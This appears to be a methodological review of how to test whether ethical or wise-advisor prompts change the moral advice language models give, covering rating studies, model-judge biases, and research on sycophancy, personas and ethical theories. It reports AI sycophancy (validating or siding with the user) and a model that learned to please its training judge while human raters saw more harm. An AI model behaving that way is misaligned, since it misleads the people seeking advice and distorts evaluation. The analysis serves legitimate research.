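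Removing the argument from a piece of advice also makes the advice shorter. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) avoided this problem by using filler. In one of its dilemmas, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. A chatbot recommended taking the higher price, then gave good reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as that an underpriced laptop might feel unappreciated. The 663 participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale before and after reading the advice.

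The recommendation with filler moved people about 7 points towards selling at the higher price, and good reasons were no more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if nothing in it looks obviously wrong. But participants still rated the chatbot's quality higher when it gave good reasons than when it gave filler, and lowest when it gave absurd reasons.

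In another of their experiments, the verdict strongly affected people's ratings of the advice. For each of six dilemmas, GPT-4o wrote four sentences favouring a generous act and four favouring a self-interested one. People rated the generous advice 78.9 out of 100 on average and the self-interested advice 39.2. The reasons differed too, so the verdict may not explain the whole gap. Still, a stance prompt that made a model recommend the generous option more often could raise its ratings considerably without improving its reasoning.

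### Two blinded studies of advice

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* asked raters more specific questions than which answer was wiser. It distinguished constructive support and constructive challenge from empty comfort and harshness that offers no way forward. The researchers trained three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that mostly reassured people, to imitate human-written advice. These versions challenged advice seekers more often, but much of the challenge was merely harsh.

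In the first study, 178 people with experience of giving advice read six anonymous replies to each of four situations. They ranked the replies by what the advice seeker would want now and, separately, by what would help them make progress in the longer term, even if it was less comforting. They placed the imitation models above the original in 23% to 25% of the rankings for immediate preference and 25% to 26% of those for longer-term help.

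Raters were probably not choosing comfort over honesty. The first ranking alone left that possibility open, but in the second, the imitation models did just as badly when the question allowed for uncomfortable advice. The rankings do not show what raters disliked, because advice written by people differs from a model's in approach, wording, content, tone and format at once. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments "cannot say which part raters reject".

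The first study also included a prompt, related to a wise-advisor prompt, that told the original model to work out what the person most needed, choose a stance that would serve that need, and then answer. For immediate preference, raters placed these replies above the alternatives 64.9% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the model without this prompt. For longer-term help, the figures were 61.9% and 66.7%. In a separate evaluation, model judges found constructive challenge in about 13% of the cases that called for it, with or without the prompt, and rated the replies with the prompt as more padded.

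The second study used a different group of 159 raters to test models trained on advice that a model had written. For one of these models, the researchers selected replies with an approach close to a human advisor's, then trained the model further to improve its quality ratings. It ranked above the original 49.5% of the time for immediate preference and 56.3% of the time for longer-term help. Given this gap of 6.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0), raters distinguished between what people want to hear and what would help them, and the researchers would have missed this if they had asked only which reply was better.

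Raters also scored this model's advice as more likely to cause harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. In both studies, raters predicted how advice would affect someone else, and nobody followed up with the people who had asked for it.

### Model judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. A model judge may favour the longer answer, the one with fewer hedges, or the one it reads first. An experimenter can test for length bias by having the judge compare an answer with a copy that repeats its points in other words. To test for hedging bias, the copy can instead add "perhaps" to remarks that don't affect the verdict. To test for position bias, the judge can compare the same two answers in both orders.

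In 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reported that a small Gemma model trained on its own preferences came to write firmer, less qualified answers, which suggests that it had favoured firmness when judging. The same year, Choi and colleagues found that the models they tested favoured alternatives written by GPT-5, while people showed no such preference.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* compared two model judges, from the Gemma and Qwen families, with the human raters in its first study. On pairs of replies, the judges agreed with the majority of raters 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By comparison, Huang's two readers agreed on 99.3% of answers when they only had to record which verdict an answer stated.

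The judges' scores correlated with people's average ratings at 0.29 to 0.63, depending on the quality being rated. Among replies from the same model and prompt, the correlations fell to between 0.17 and 0.39. The judges could therefore recognize a generally poor set of replies but were much worse at telling which of two similar replies people would prefer. Detecting a modest effect from a stance prompt requires this finer judgment.

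Judges can also be wrong about whether a change is an improvement. For the most successful model in the second study, the judges and the human raters gave these average changes from the original, on seven-point scales:

| Quality | Model judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and accountability | +0.98 | +0.15 |
| Potential harm | −0.36 | +0.21 |

The two model judges' scores showed a large gain in truthfulness and less harm, while human ratings showed a small gain and more harm. One of the judges had supplied the training feedback, so the model had learned to produce answers that this judge scored highly. But the other judge gave nearly the same scores for truthfulness, so agreement between two model judges does not guarantee that people will agree with them.

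A judge's scores overstate the quality of answers selected by those scores, even without any training. When Gemma chose the best of 64 replies to each situation, Qwen's scores showed only 56% of the improvement that Gemma's did. An experimenter who tries many wise-advisor prompts and keeps the one that a judge scores highest should expect the same problem and evaluate the chosen prompt with people, or at least a different judge.

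### Hiding the prompt and matching length

The simplest remedy is to hide which prompt produced each answer, because labels affect people's choices. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, participants favoured Appiah's advice over GPT-4's in 53.2% of choices when they knew who had written each reply, and in 46.3% when they didn't.

Raters who aren't told whether an answer came from AI may still guess. Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with judgments they believed came from AI, whether or not they were right, and that length, typos and the use of "I" influenced that belief. To limit this, *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* removed bullet points and other signs of AI writing before clinicians rated the answers. In a test of a stance prompt, both answers come from the same model, but raters may recognize the ethical voice and reward the answer that seems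 to show more effort.

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, found that raters identified AI replies more easily than Reddit comments, yet still ranked the AI replies higher. Even perfect blinding would not remove that kind of preference, because raters who don't know which prompt produced an answer can still be swayed by its tone.

Another remedy is to match the length of the answers. Aharoni and colleagues limited GPT-4 to 600 characters because its first answers were much longer than the students'. The new answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', and 70% of raters later named length as a difference between the human and computer passages. A stricter limit could have removed that difference, but it might also have cut some of GPT-4's reasons.

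A word limit can undermine a test of a stance prompt. A model that has only 50 words may leave out the flatmate's side of the story, and with it the reason for a different verdict. Padding the plain answer instead keeps its verdict and reasons but makes it tedious to read, so raters may prefer the stance prompt's answer simply because it has less filler.

### Statistical control for length

Instead of changing the answers, an experimenter can estimate how much length contributes to the ratings and subtract it. A simple model is:

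rating = a + b × stance + c × (words / 100)

Here "stance" is 1 for answers with the stance prompt and 0 for the others, c is the change in rating for an extra 100 words, and b is the rating difference between answers of equal length with and without the prompt. Suppose plain answers average 120 words and a rating of 5.0, while answers with a wise-advisor prompt average 300 words and 5.6. If c is 0.2, the extra 180 words account for 0.36 of the 0.6-point difference, so b is 0.24.

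The result is reliable only if both conditions produce some answers of similar length. If every plain answer has fewer than 150 words and every answer with the stance prompt has more than 250, the formula still produces a value for b, but only by assuming that the effect of length continues in a straight line across the gap. The estimate of c can also be wrong if hard dilemmas lead to both longer answers and lower ratings, so the experimenter should estimate it from several answers to the same dilemma.

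The prompt may also improve an answer by making it longer. If the extra 180 words explain the flatmate's position, subtracting their effect removes an improvement that the prompt made. Reporting the difference both with and without the correction is therefore safer. The adjusted figure still includes the effects of warmth, vocabulary and layout, which the formula doesn't measure.

### Rewriting every answer in one style

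A more ambitious remedy is to have a model rewrite all the answers in the same neutral style. Raters can then compare the verdicts and reasons without seeing the original styles, as long as the rewriting preserves the answers' content.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* tested this on 15,705 replies from one of its imitation models. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rewrote each reply with instructions to change its register but keep its verdict, stance, depth and degree of certainty. The forum's verdict labels, such as "YTA", appeared in 24% of the originals and none of the rewrites. The median length rose from 51 words to 116.

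The rewriting also changed the approach of most replies. Only 36.5% kept their original classification, and 38% of the constructive challenges became constructive support. Some of these changes may be labelling errors, because the GPT models that the researchers checked exactly matched an author's scores only about half the time on one of the two scales used for the classification. But a model that usually reassures people would also be expected to turn some challenges into support.

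A similar rewrite could easily alter a verdict about the cat. "You broke your promise, so go and apologize" might become "It could help to acknowledge how your flatmate feels and consider an apology," which drops the judgment that the person did wrong and owes an apology. If the stance prompt had produced the original answer and the bare question had produced a gentle reassurance, the two answers would look much alike after rewriting, and the experimenter might conclude that the prompt had no effect.

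Rewriting does not always change the verdict. When Isley and colleagues had models restyle answers to be more receptive, the measured verdicts hardly moved, though those models were much stronger and had written the answers themselves. In any test, readers should record the verdict, its firmness and the main reasons before and after rewriting. The experimenter should also report how many rewrites changed any of these under each prompt. If rewriting mostly alters answers that blame the person asking, discarding the altered ones would make such answers look rarer than they were.

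### Crossing verdict with style

A crossed design presents every verdict in every style. For the cat, verdict A is that the person was not in the wrong and verdict B is that they were. A writer prepares a plain and a reflective version of each, keeping the same reasons in both versions of a verdict. Raters might then give these average scores for wisdom:

| Verdict | Plain | Reflective | Average |
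|---|---|---|---|
| A: not in the wrong | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| B: in the wrong | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Average | 4.8 | 5.6 | |

The usual comparison is between the plain answer with verdict A and the reflective answer with verdict B. It shows a gain of 0.4, which looks like support for the new verdict. The full table shows that verdict B costs 0.4 points in either style, while the reflective style adds 0.8 to either verdict:

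5.4 − 5.0 = −0.4 (verdict) + 0.8 (style)

Raters actually preferred the old verdict, and the style more than made up for the new one.

These figures can also help explain a stance prompt's overall rating. Suppose the prompt makes every answer reflective but changes the verdict from A to B in only 10% of dilemmas. If the effects are the same in every dilemma, the average rating should rise by 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.76 points. Nearly all of this difference would come from style, and the ratings would contain almost no information about the changed verdicts.

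The effect of style may depend on the verdict. If reflective B had scored 5.0 instead of 5.4, the reflective style would add 0.8 points to verdict A but only 0.4 to verdict B. This could happen if raters found a soothing voice out of place in an answer that assigns blame. The average effect of style would then be 0.6, which doesn't match the effect on either verdict, so the experimenter should report all four scores.

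Detecting such an interaction takes more data than detecting the main effects. With 200 independent ratings of each version and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is about 0.11 for the main effect of verdict or style, but about 0.21 for the difference between the two style effects. These errors will be larger if the same people rate several dilemmas. Each person should see only one version of a dilemma, because someone who reads all four will notice what has changed.

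The design cannot fully separate a verdict from its reasons. A writer arguing that the person did wrong has to mention something that a writer clearing them can leave out, and a writer may argue one side better than the other. Having several writers prepare the answers reduces this problem. A lower score for verdict B also shows only that raters liked it less. They may share the writer's sympathy for someone who wanted to go to a birthday party.

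### When tone is part of good advice

Removing the effect of style makes sense when testing whether the verdict changed, but tone can matter in its own right when testing whether people get better advice. Someone who is upset may stop reading after "Yes, you were in the wrong" but take in the same judgment if the answer first acknowledges that they had made sure the cat had food. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* therefore has raters score how well a reply balances comfort, validation, challenge and directness for the situation, separately from its truthfulness and potential harm.

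Tone can also carry information. A stern answer implies a more serious wrong than a gentle one, even if both say the person was at fault. Rewriting both answers in the same neutral voice would remove a difference the person asking could reasonably want to know about. In such cases, the experimenter can ask readers how serious each answer makes the wrong sound and treat their judgments as part of the verdict.

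A pleasing tone doesn't help if it makes a bad verdict easier to accept. An experimenter can test whether a stance prompt improves the delivery by holding the conclusion fixed and asking raters, "If this person was in the wrong, which answer tells them so in the more helpful way?" A second group of raters can judge the conclusion from a one-line statement of it, without seeing either answer. A wise-advisor prompt might improve the delivery without making any difference to the second group's judgments, and it would then still be worth using for its delivery.

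## What ethical and perspective prompts have been found to change

A limited literature search found no test of an impartial-spectator prompt, and none of the experiments described here used wise-advisor wording. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, a theoretical paper, argues that people could accept an AI as a spectator only if they could question and challenge its judgments.

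The evidence therefore comes from related prompts that describe a virtuous character, discourage flattery, change the point of view, assign a persona or name an ethical theory. Most experiments recorded either the models' choices or features of their language, and very few recorded both.

### A virtuous character in a group conversation

*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) tests the prompt most like a wise-advisor prompt. This virtue prompt describes the model as "a thoughtful, empathetic person who is sensitive to the experiences of others" and encourages it to trust its own ethical judgment. Fukui compared the prompt with no ethical instruction, four short rules such as respecting minority opinions, and similar rules with a reason for each.

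Fukui ran more than 600 simulations in Japanese and English with four models. In each simulation, ten copies of a model talked with one another for 16 turns. A scripted facilitator put them under growing pressure, moving from harmless topics to sexual remarks, shaming and threats of exclusion. The copies could speak to the group, whisper to one another or write private monologues.

The models never had to give a verdict on a dilemma. Fukui counted keywords instead, and the main measure, the dissociation index, combines three quantities:

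dissociation = private monologue + protective language − sexual language

Each quantity is measured in standard deviations from its average. Fukui interprets a high score as a gap between private thought and public compliance. But a model that followed the instructions, by avoiding sexual language and protecting others, would also score higher. A change in the index therefore doesn't show whether a prompt made the models better or worse, or whether it changed their verdicts.

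The table shows how far the virtue prompt moved the index compared with no ethical instruction, in standard deviations.

| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.21 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.01 | −0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.28 | −0.42 |

Only the Japanese result for Llama remained significant after Fukui corrected for multiple tests. Fukui presents it as a replication of an earlier finding, but the Llama simulations came from the same earlier project as the hypothesis, so the result only weakly confirms the hypothesis. Every copy also received heavy alignment instructions in all conditions, so the comparison has no truly bare prompt, and the virtue prompt may have had little further effect.

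For Llama, Fukui included a rule-based control prompt as long as the virtue prompt. In Japanese, the index was 0.26 standard deviations higher with the virtue prompt than with this control. Fukui concludes that the difference came from the instruction's content rather than its length. But with about 25 simulations in each condition, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8, so the two prompts may have had the same effect.

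The form of the instruction made the most difference for Sonnet. Its index was higher with reasoned rules than with the virtue prompt, by 1.4 points in English and 1.5 in Japanese. Each difference is about twice its standard error. This suggests that two ethical prompts can affect the same model differently, but Fukui noticed the pattern while exploring the data, and the index is based on keywords.

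Fukui also measured how much of the instruction's wording reappeared in the output, and expected models that echoed the instruction more to show more ethical processing. There were three measures of ethical processing: the number of phrases that signal deliberation, such as "from her perspective" and "another option"; how consistent a model's values were from one dilemma to the next; and how often it referred to other members as individuals. Across 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, echoing had no detectable correlation with any of the three (r = −0.16, 0.26 and 0.06).

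This doesn't establish that echoing and deliberation are unrelated. With 24 data points, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.55 or larger. The points are also not independent, since each model supplies six of them. Fukui acknowledges the low statistical power and reports small correlations, from −0.11 to 0.19, across 413 single runs. Those correlations don't account for the grouping of runs by model.

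GPT-4o mini echoed the instructions more than any other model in nearly all conditions, yet it produced only 4.0 deliberation phrases per copy in English, compared with Sonnet's 43.7. Sonnet also wrote two and a half times as much, so the gap shrinks from elevenfold to about fourfold when measured per 1,000 characters (0.09 for GPT-4o mini and 0.39 for Sonnet). The remaining gap could still be a difference in style, because a model can write "from her perspective" without giving her perspective any weight. Fukui calls the keyword measures coarse and unvalidated for this reason.

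### Requests for criticism

Forced-choice questions provide better evidence that an instruction can change a model's verdict. In early studies from 2023, Ganguli et al. and Tamkin et al. found that instructions against bias changed models' answers to such questions. Later studies tested instructions against siding with the user and found mixed results.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *ELEPHANT*, compared six remedies on 4,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. The forum had blamed half of the writers and cleared the rest. The most successful remedy was a sentence asking for "direct advice, even if critical". The models could answer only "YTA" or "NTA", so any change in their answers was a change of verdict.

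| Model | Blamed writers whom the model cleared | Cleared writers whom the model blamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 41% | 5% → 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% → 32% | 14% → 22% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% → 8% | 38% → 77% |
| Average of six models | 48% → 26% | 23% → 46% |

The request almost halved the models' errors on writers the forum had blamed, but doubled their errors on writers it had not blamed. A test of only the first group would have missed the increase. Overall, the six models blamed 60% of writers instead of 37%, while the gap between how often they blamed the two groups stayed at about 29 points. The request therefore made the models harsher without making them better at telling the groups apart, although GPT-4o's accuracy did rise slightly, from 72% to 75%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the average leaves out, none of the remedies improved on the ordinary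 prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made nearly all the models worse.

Cheng and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to avoid particular kinds of flattery in open-ended advice. The instructions lowered its flattery scores, but it often challenged users' assumptions only superficially, where human advisors had challenged them helpfully.

For the later version of the study, the researchers reworded such instructions to ask the model to be less validating or less indirect only when appropriate. When both parties to a quarrel gave their accounts, GPT-4o was indirect with both in 3% of pairs, down from 60%. But it validated both in 97%, up from 69%, although the instruction called for less validation. The model's style therefore changed greatly, but the effect on its verdicts is unknown because the researchers did not collect forced choices under these instructions.

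### A plain instruction that sometimes backfired

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested an instruction against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. They added a remark to each question that favoured one answer, such as "I'm certain OP is the asshole", where OP is the writer of the post. They then reversed the remark and compared the results:

S = log₁₀(share of "yes" after a remark favouring yes / share of "yes" after a remark favouring no)

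If a model answers yes 60% of the time after the first remark and 30% after the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. S is 0 if the remarks don't change the model's answers, and negative if they move its answers away from the user's view. Every answer was a single token.

On contested questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, Bhalla and Gligorić instructed models "Do not be sycophantic" and warned them not to let the user's premise affect the answer. This partly reduced S in Claude Sonnet 4.6 but increased it in Llama 4 Scout, and it made Claude Haiku 4.5 more likely to disagree with the user. For Claude Opus 4.6, the paper's discussion section reports overcorrection, but its results section reports that S only approached zero. The instruction helped least when users sounded certain, which was also when models generally followed them most.

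A more detailed prompt with ten worked examples was more effective. In each example, the model identified what the user was suggesting, considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and then reasoned from general knowledge before deciding. When users' remarks expressed medium certainty, S in Llama fell from 0.97 to 0.07. Llama had been about nine times as likely to say yes when the user favoured yes, but with the examples it was only 1.2 times as likely. The prompt did not help Haiku, which moved even further away from users' views.

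Two checks make this result more convincing. The models still gave a mix of yes and no answers, so they had not become insensitive by always answering the same way. Sonnet also still responded to actual evidence from the user. But the detailed prompt let models reason before answering, while the plain instruction allowed only one token. A control prompt with the same amount of reasoning but no step about the opposite suggestion would show whether the reasoning or that step made the difference.

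An impartial-spectator prompt that only mentions impartiality is more like the plain instruction than the worked examples. If the *SWAY* results also apply to impartial-spectator prompts, such a prompt could have opposite effects in different models, and one that explains how to consider the other person's account would be more reliable.

### Changes of perspective

The clearest case of a model's style changing without its verdict comes from the later version of *ELEPHANT*, which changed the question by rewriting both sides of each quarrel in the third person.

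| Model | Clears both parties | Validates both parties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% → 35% | 69% → 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% → 64% | 64% → 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% → 68% | 57% → 4% |

Llama 3.3 70B almost stopped validating both parties but cleared both of wrongdoing as often as before. Someone who read only its free-text answers could easily have mistaken the cooler tone for impartiality. Some of the drop in validation may come from the scoring, because an answer about somebody else has no user to reassure. The verdicts also came from forced-choice answers, while the validation scores came from separate free-text answers. Even so, such a large drop in validation with so little change in verdicts is strong evidence that a model can become less validating without judging differently.

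A prompt can ask the model to take a third-person perspective. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested this in conversations where a user keeps pressing the model to change its position. In the best case, sycophancy in debates fell by 63.8%. However, a model that holds its position for longer may be more independent or only more stubborn.

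The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the user's wording, comparing "I believe..." with "the user believes..." in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. First-person wording increased sycophancy, according to Bhalla and Gligorić's summary. Two model judges scored the responses against a rubric, so a lower score could reflect a different verdict, a less flattering tone or both.

Perspective has a much larger effect when the prompt asks the model to take the role of someone in the dispute. Liu and colleagues asked models to imagine being either the narrator or the other party in posts about relationships, and to rate blame from 1 (strongly the narrator's) to 5 (strongly the other party's).

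| Perspective | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Third person | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

The scores for the two roles differ by about 1.5 points in each model, and both models shift blame away from the person they are playing. These role prompts are similar to the partisan prompts that an experimenter could compare with an impartial-spectator prompt. The third-person prompt did not mention impartiality, but its score lies between the two role scores, as an impartial judgment should.

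Llama's results call for some caution, because reversing the order of the two options moved its third-person score from 2.71 to 3.05, almost as much as playing the opponent did. The same reversal moved GPT-4o's score by only 0.13. An average rating also combines the verdict with how firmly the model gives it, as do the scores that Pradhan and colleagues used.

### Personas and recorded choices

Liu and colleagues also gave four models 500 personas, each combining six kinds of trait, and tested them on 131 dilemmas. Political ideology and personality had the strongest effects on blame, while social class had no significant effect. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most and libertarian-left personas least. People had been evenly divided over these dilemmas, so the effects are probably larger than they would be in clear-cut cases.

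Adding a persona had no consistent effect of its own. With a persona, GPT-4o assigned narrators more blame, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 assigned them less. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.86 without a persona and about 2.72 with one, a difference about as large as the effect of reversing the options. A test of a wise-advisor prompt therefore needs a control with a different persona as well as one with no persona.

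The same study measured rhetoric, but only when personas debated each other. Libertarian-left personas made more emotional appeals, and authoritarian ones relied more on credibility and authority. Personas therefore affected both judgments and rhetoric, but the study measured these at different stages, so it doesn't show whether a persona that changed the style of a particular answer also changed its verdict.

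Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, used forced choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. A typical prompt described the model as "a conservative person" and called for responses that matched this persona. The researchers tested 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, such as old and young or conservative and progressive, on 10,000 scenarios. For each persona, they estimated nine preferences on a scale from −1 to 1, including those for sparing the young, pedestrians and people of high social status. They then calculated the distance between opposing personas:

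distance = √(sum of the nine squared differences in preference)

In GPT-4o, the conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, the largest distance for any pair. They differed mainly on social status. GPT-4o normally preferred to spare people of higher status, and the progressive persona reversed this preference. Among people, political views made little difference to the choices. GPT-4o with the progressive persona was further from real progressives (a distance of 1.16) than GPT-4o without a persona was from people in general (0.85). The persona's choices may have reflected a stereotype of progressives, and telling a model to be wise could likewise produce a stereotype of wisdom.

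Refusals may distort such results, at least for Llama 2. Without a persona, the model gave a clear choice in 93% of scenarios, but it did so in only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a religious person. Its apparent preferences under those two personas come from the few scenarios it answered clearly. GPT-4o gave a clear choice in at least 89% of scenarios under every persona, so its results are more trustworthy.

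Some of the measured distance between personas may also be due to chance. A distance cannot be negative, so even two runs of the same persona would be some distance apart, and Kim and colleagues do not report how far. They also built their scenarios with Takemoto's method. Oh and Demberg later found that, with this method, Llama 2 mostly picked whichever outcome was labeled "Case 1".

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, did separate the effect of personas from variation between runs. They gave 15 models 100 personas and a questionnaire of 30 moral questions, which the models answered with ratings from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times as every persona. The researchers calculated two quantities for each model:

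robustness = 1 / average standard deviation between runs of the same persona

susceptibility = average standard deviation between the mean ratings of different personas

Susceptibility ranged from 0.66 to 1.04 points. Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for the least stable models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so reruns typically varied by 0.30 points in the former and 0.01 in the latter. Personas therefore changed the ratings far more than chance did, even in the least stable models. These tests used a temperature of 0.1, and reruns would differ more at higher temperatures.

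Across models, the noise floor was almost uncorrelated with how much a stance prompt changed the ratings (r = −0.03). A model whose ratings barely vary when the same prompt is repeated can still change them a great deal when given a stance prompt.

The questionnaire collects ratings rather than verdicts on dilemmas. A persona can also change how a model uses the rating scale, and one of the 100 personas lowered the ratings for all five areas of morality in the questionnaire, from care to purity. If a wise-advisor prompt did the same, every rating could fall without changing the order of the model's priorities.

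### Named ethical theories

A prompt can also name an ethical theory for the model to apply. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested such prompts with 12 open-weight models on four sets of moral questions. The models chose between two judgments, such as supporting or opposing an action, and explained their choice. The researchers compared the choices with the answers supplied with each set.

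Each of these prompts combined one of eight ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, with a list of values from psychology or the study of cultures. Care ethics combined with Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values improved accuracy the most. But because every theory came with a list, we can't credit the gain to care ethics alone. Testing the theory and the list separately, and then together, would show what each contributed.

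The study included a control prompt that asked for reasoning before the choice without naming any theory. This alone improved accuracy in every model family, so comparing a theory prompt with a request for only a label would overstate what the theory adds. A prompt to reason from first principles, also without a named theory, was one of the two best approaches overall. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model a method of reasoning.

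Higher accuracy is evidence that some verdicts changed, because the score depends only on the model's choice. Whether the new verdicts were better depends on the reference answers. One of the four sets tests deontology, the view that morality consists of duties and rules. A prompt that named deontology could raise accuracy on that set by revealing which standard the questions used.

### Specific identities and general calls to be wise

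None of these experiments uses the same dilemmas to compare prompts that name a theory or social identity with prompts that give a general instruction to be wise or impartial. They also measure results in units that cannot be converted into one another, such as keyword scores, blame ratings and distances between preferences. The table shows what each experiment recorded.

| Study | Prompt | Record of verdicts | Record of language |
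|---|---|---|---|
| Fukui | Virtuous character | None | Keywords |
| Cheng and colleagues | Request for direct advice | Forced choices | None for the same prompt |
| Bhalla and Gligorić | Instruction against sycophancy | Forced choices | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Personas and roles | Blame ratings | Rhetoric in debates |
| Kim and colleagues | Social identities | Forced choices | None |
| Costa and colleagues | Personas | Questionnaire ratings only | None |
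| Chakraborty and colleagues | Theories with lists of values | Forced choices | Quality of reasoning |

Specific identities may have larger effects than general instructions to be wise or impartial. A political persona implies views about authority and fairness, which a model can use to choose an answer. Social class implies much less about who is to blame in a quarrel, and it had no significant effect in the study by Liu and colleagues. "Wise" and "impartial" don't indicate which party to favour either. Naveed and Fain's objective prompt, the closest test of a general instruction, reduced validation far more than it reduced how often the model cleared both narrators.

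A stance prompt that changes more choices is not necessarily better. The progressive persona changed GPT-4o's choices by giving it a side to take. A prompt to judge as an impartial spectator should mostly change the verdicts that depended on who was asking. An experiment could test this by giving models quarrels told from each side, with three prompts of equal length, one naming a political identity, one naming an ethical theory and one calling for impartiality. The political prompt might change the most verdicts without reducing how often a model's verdicts on the two tellings contradict each other.
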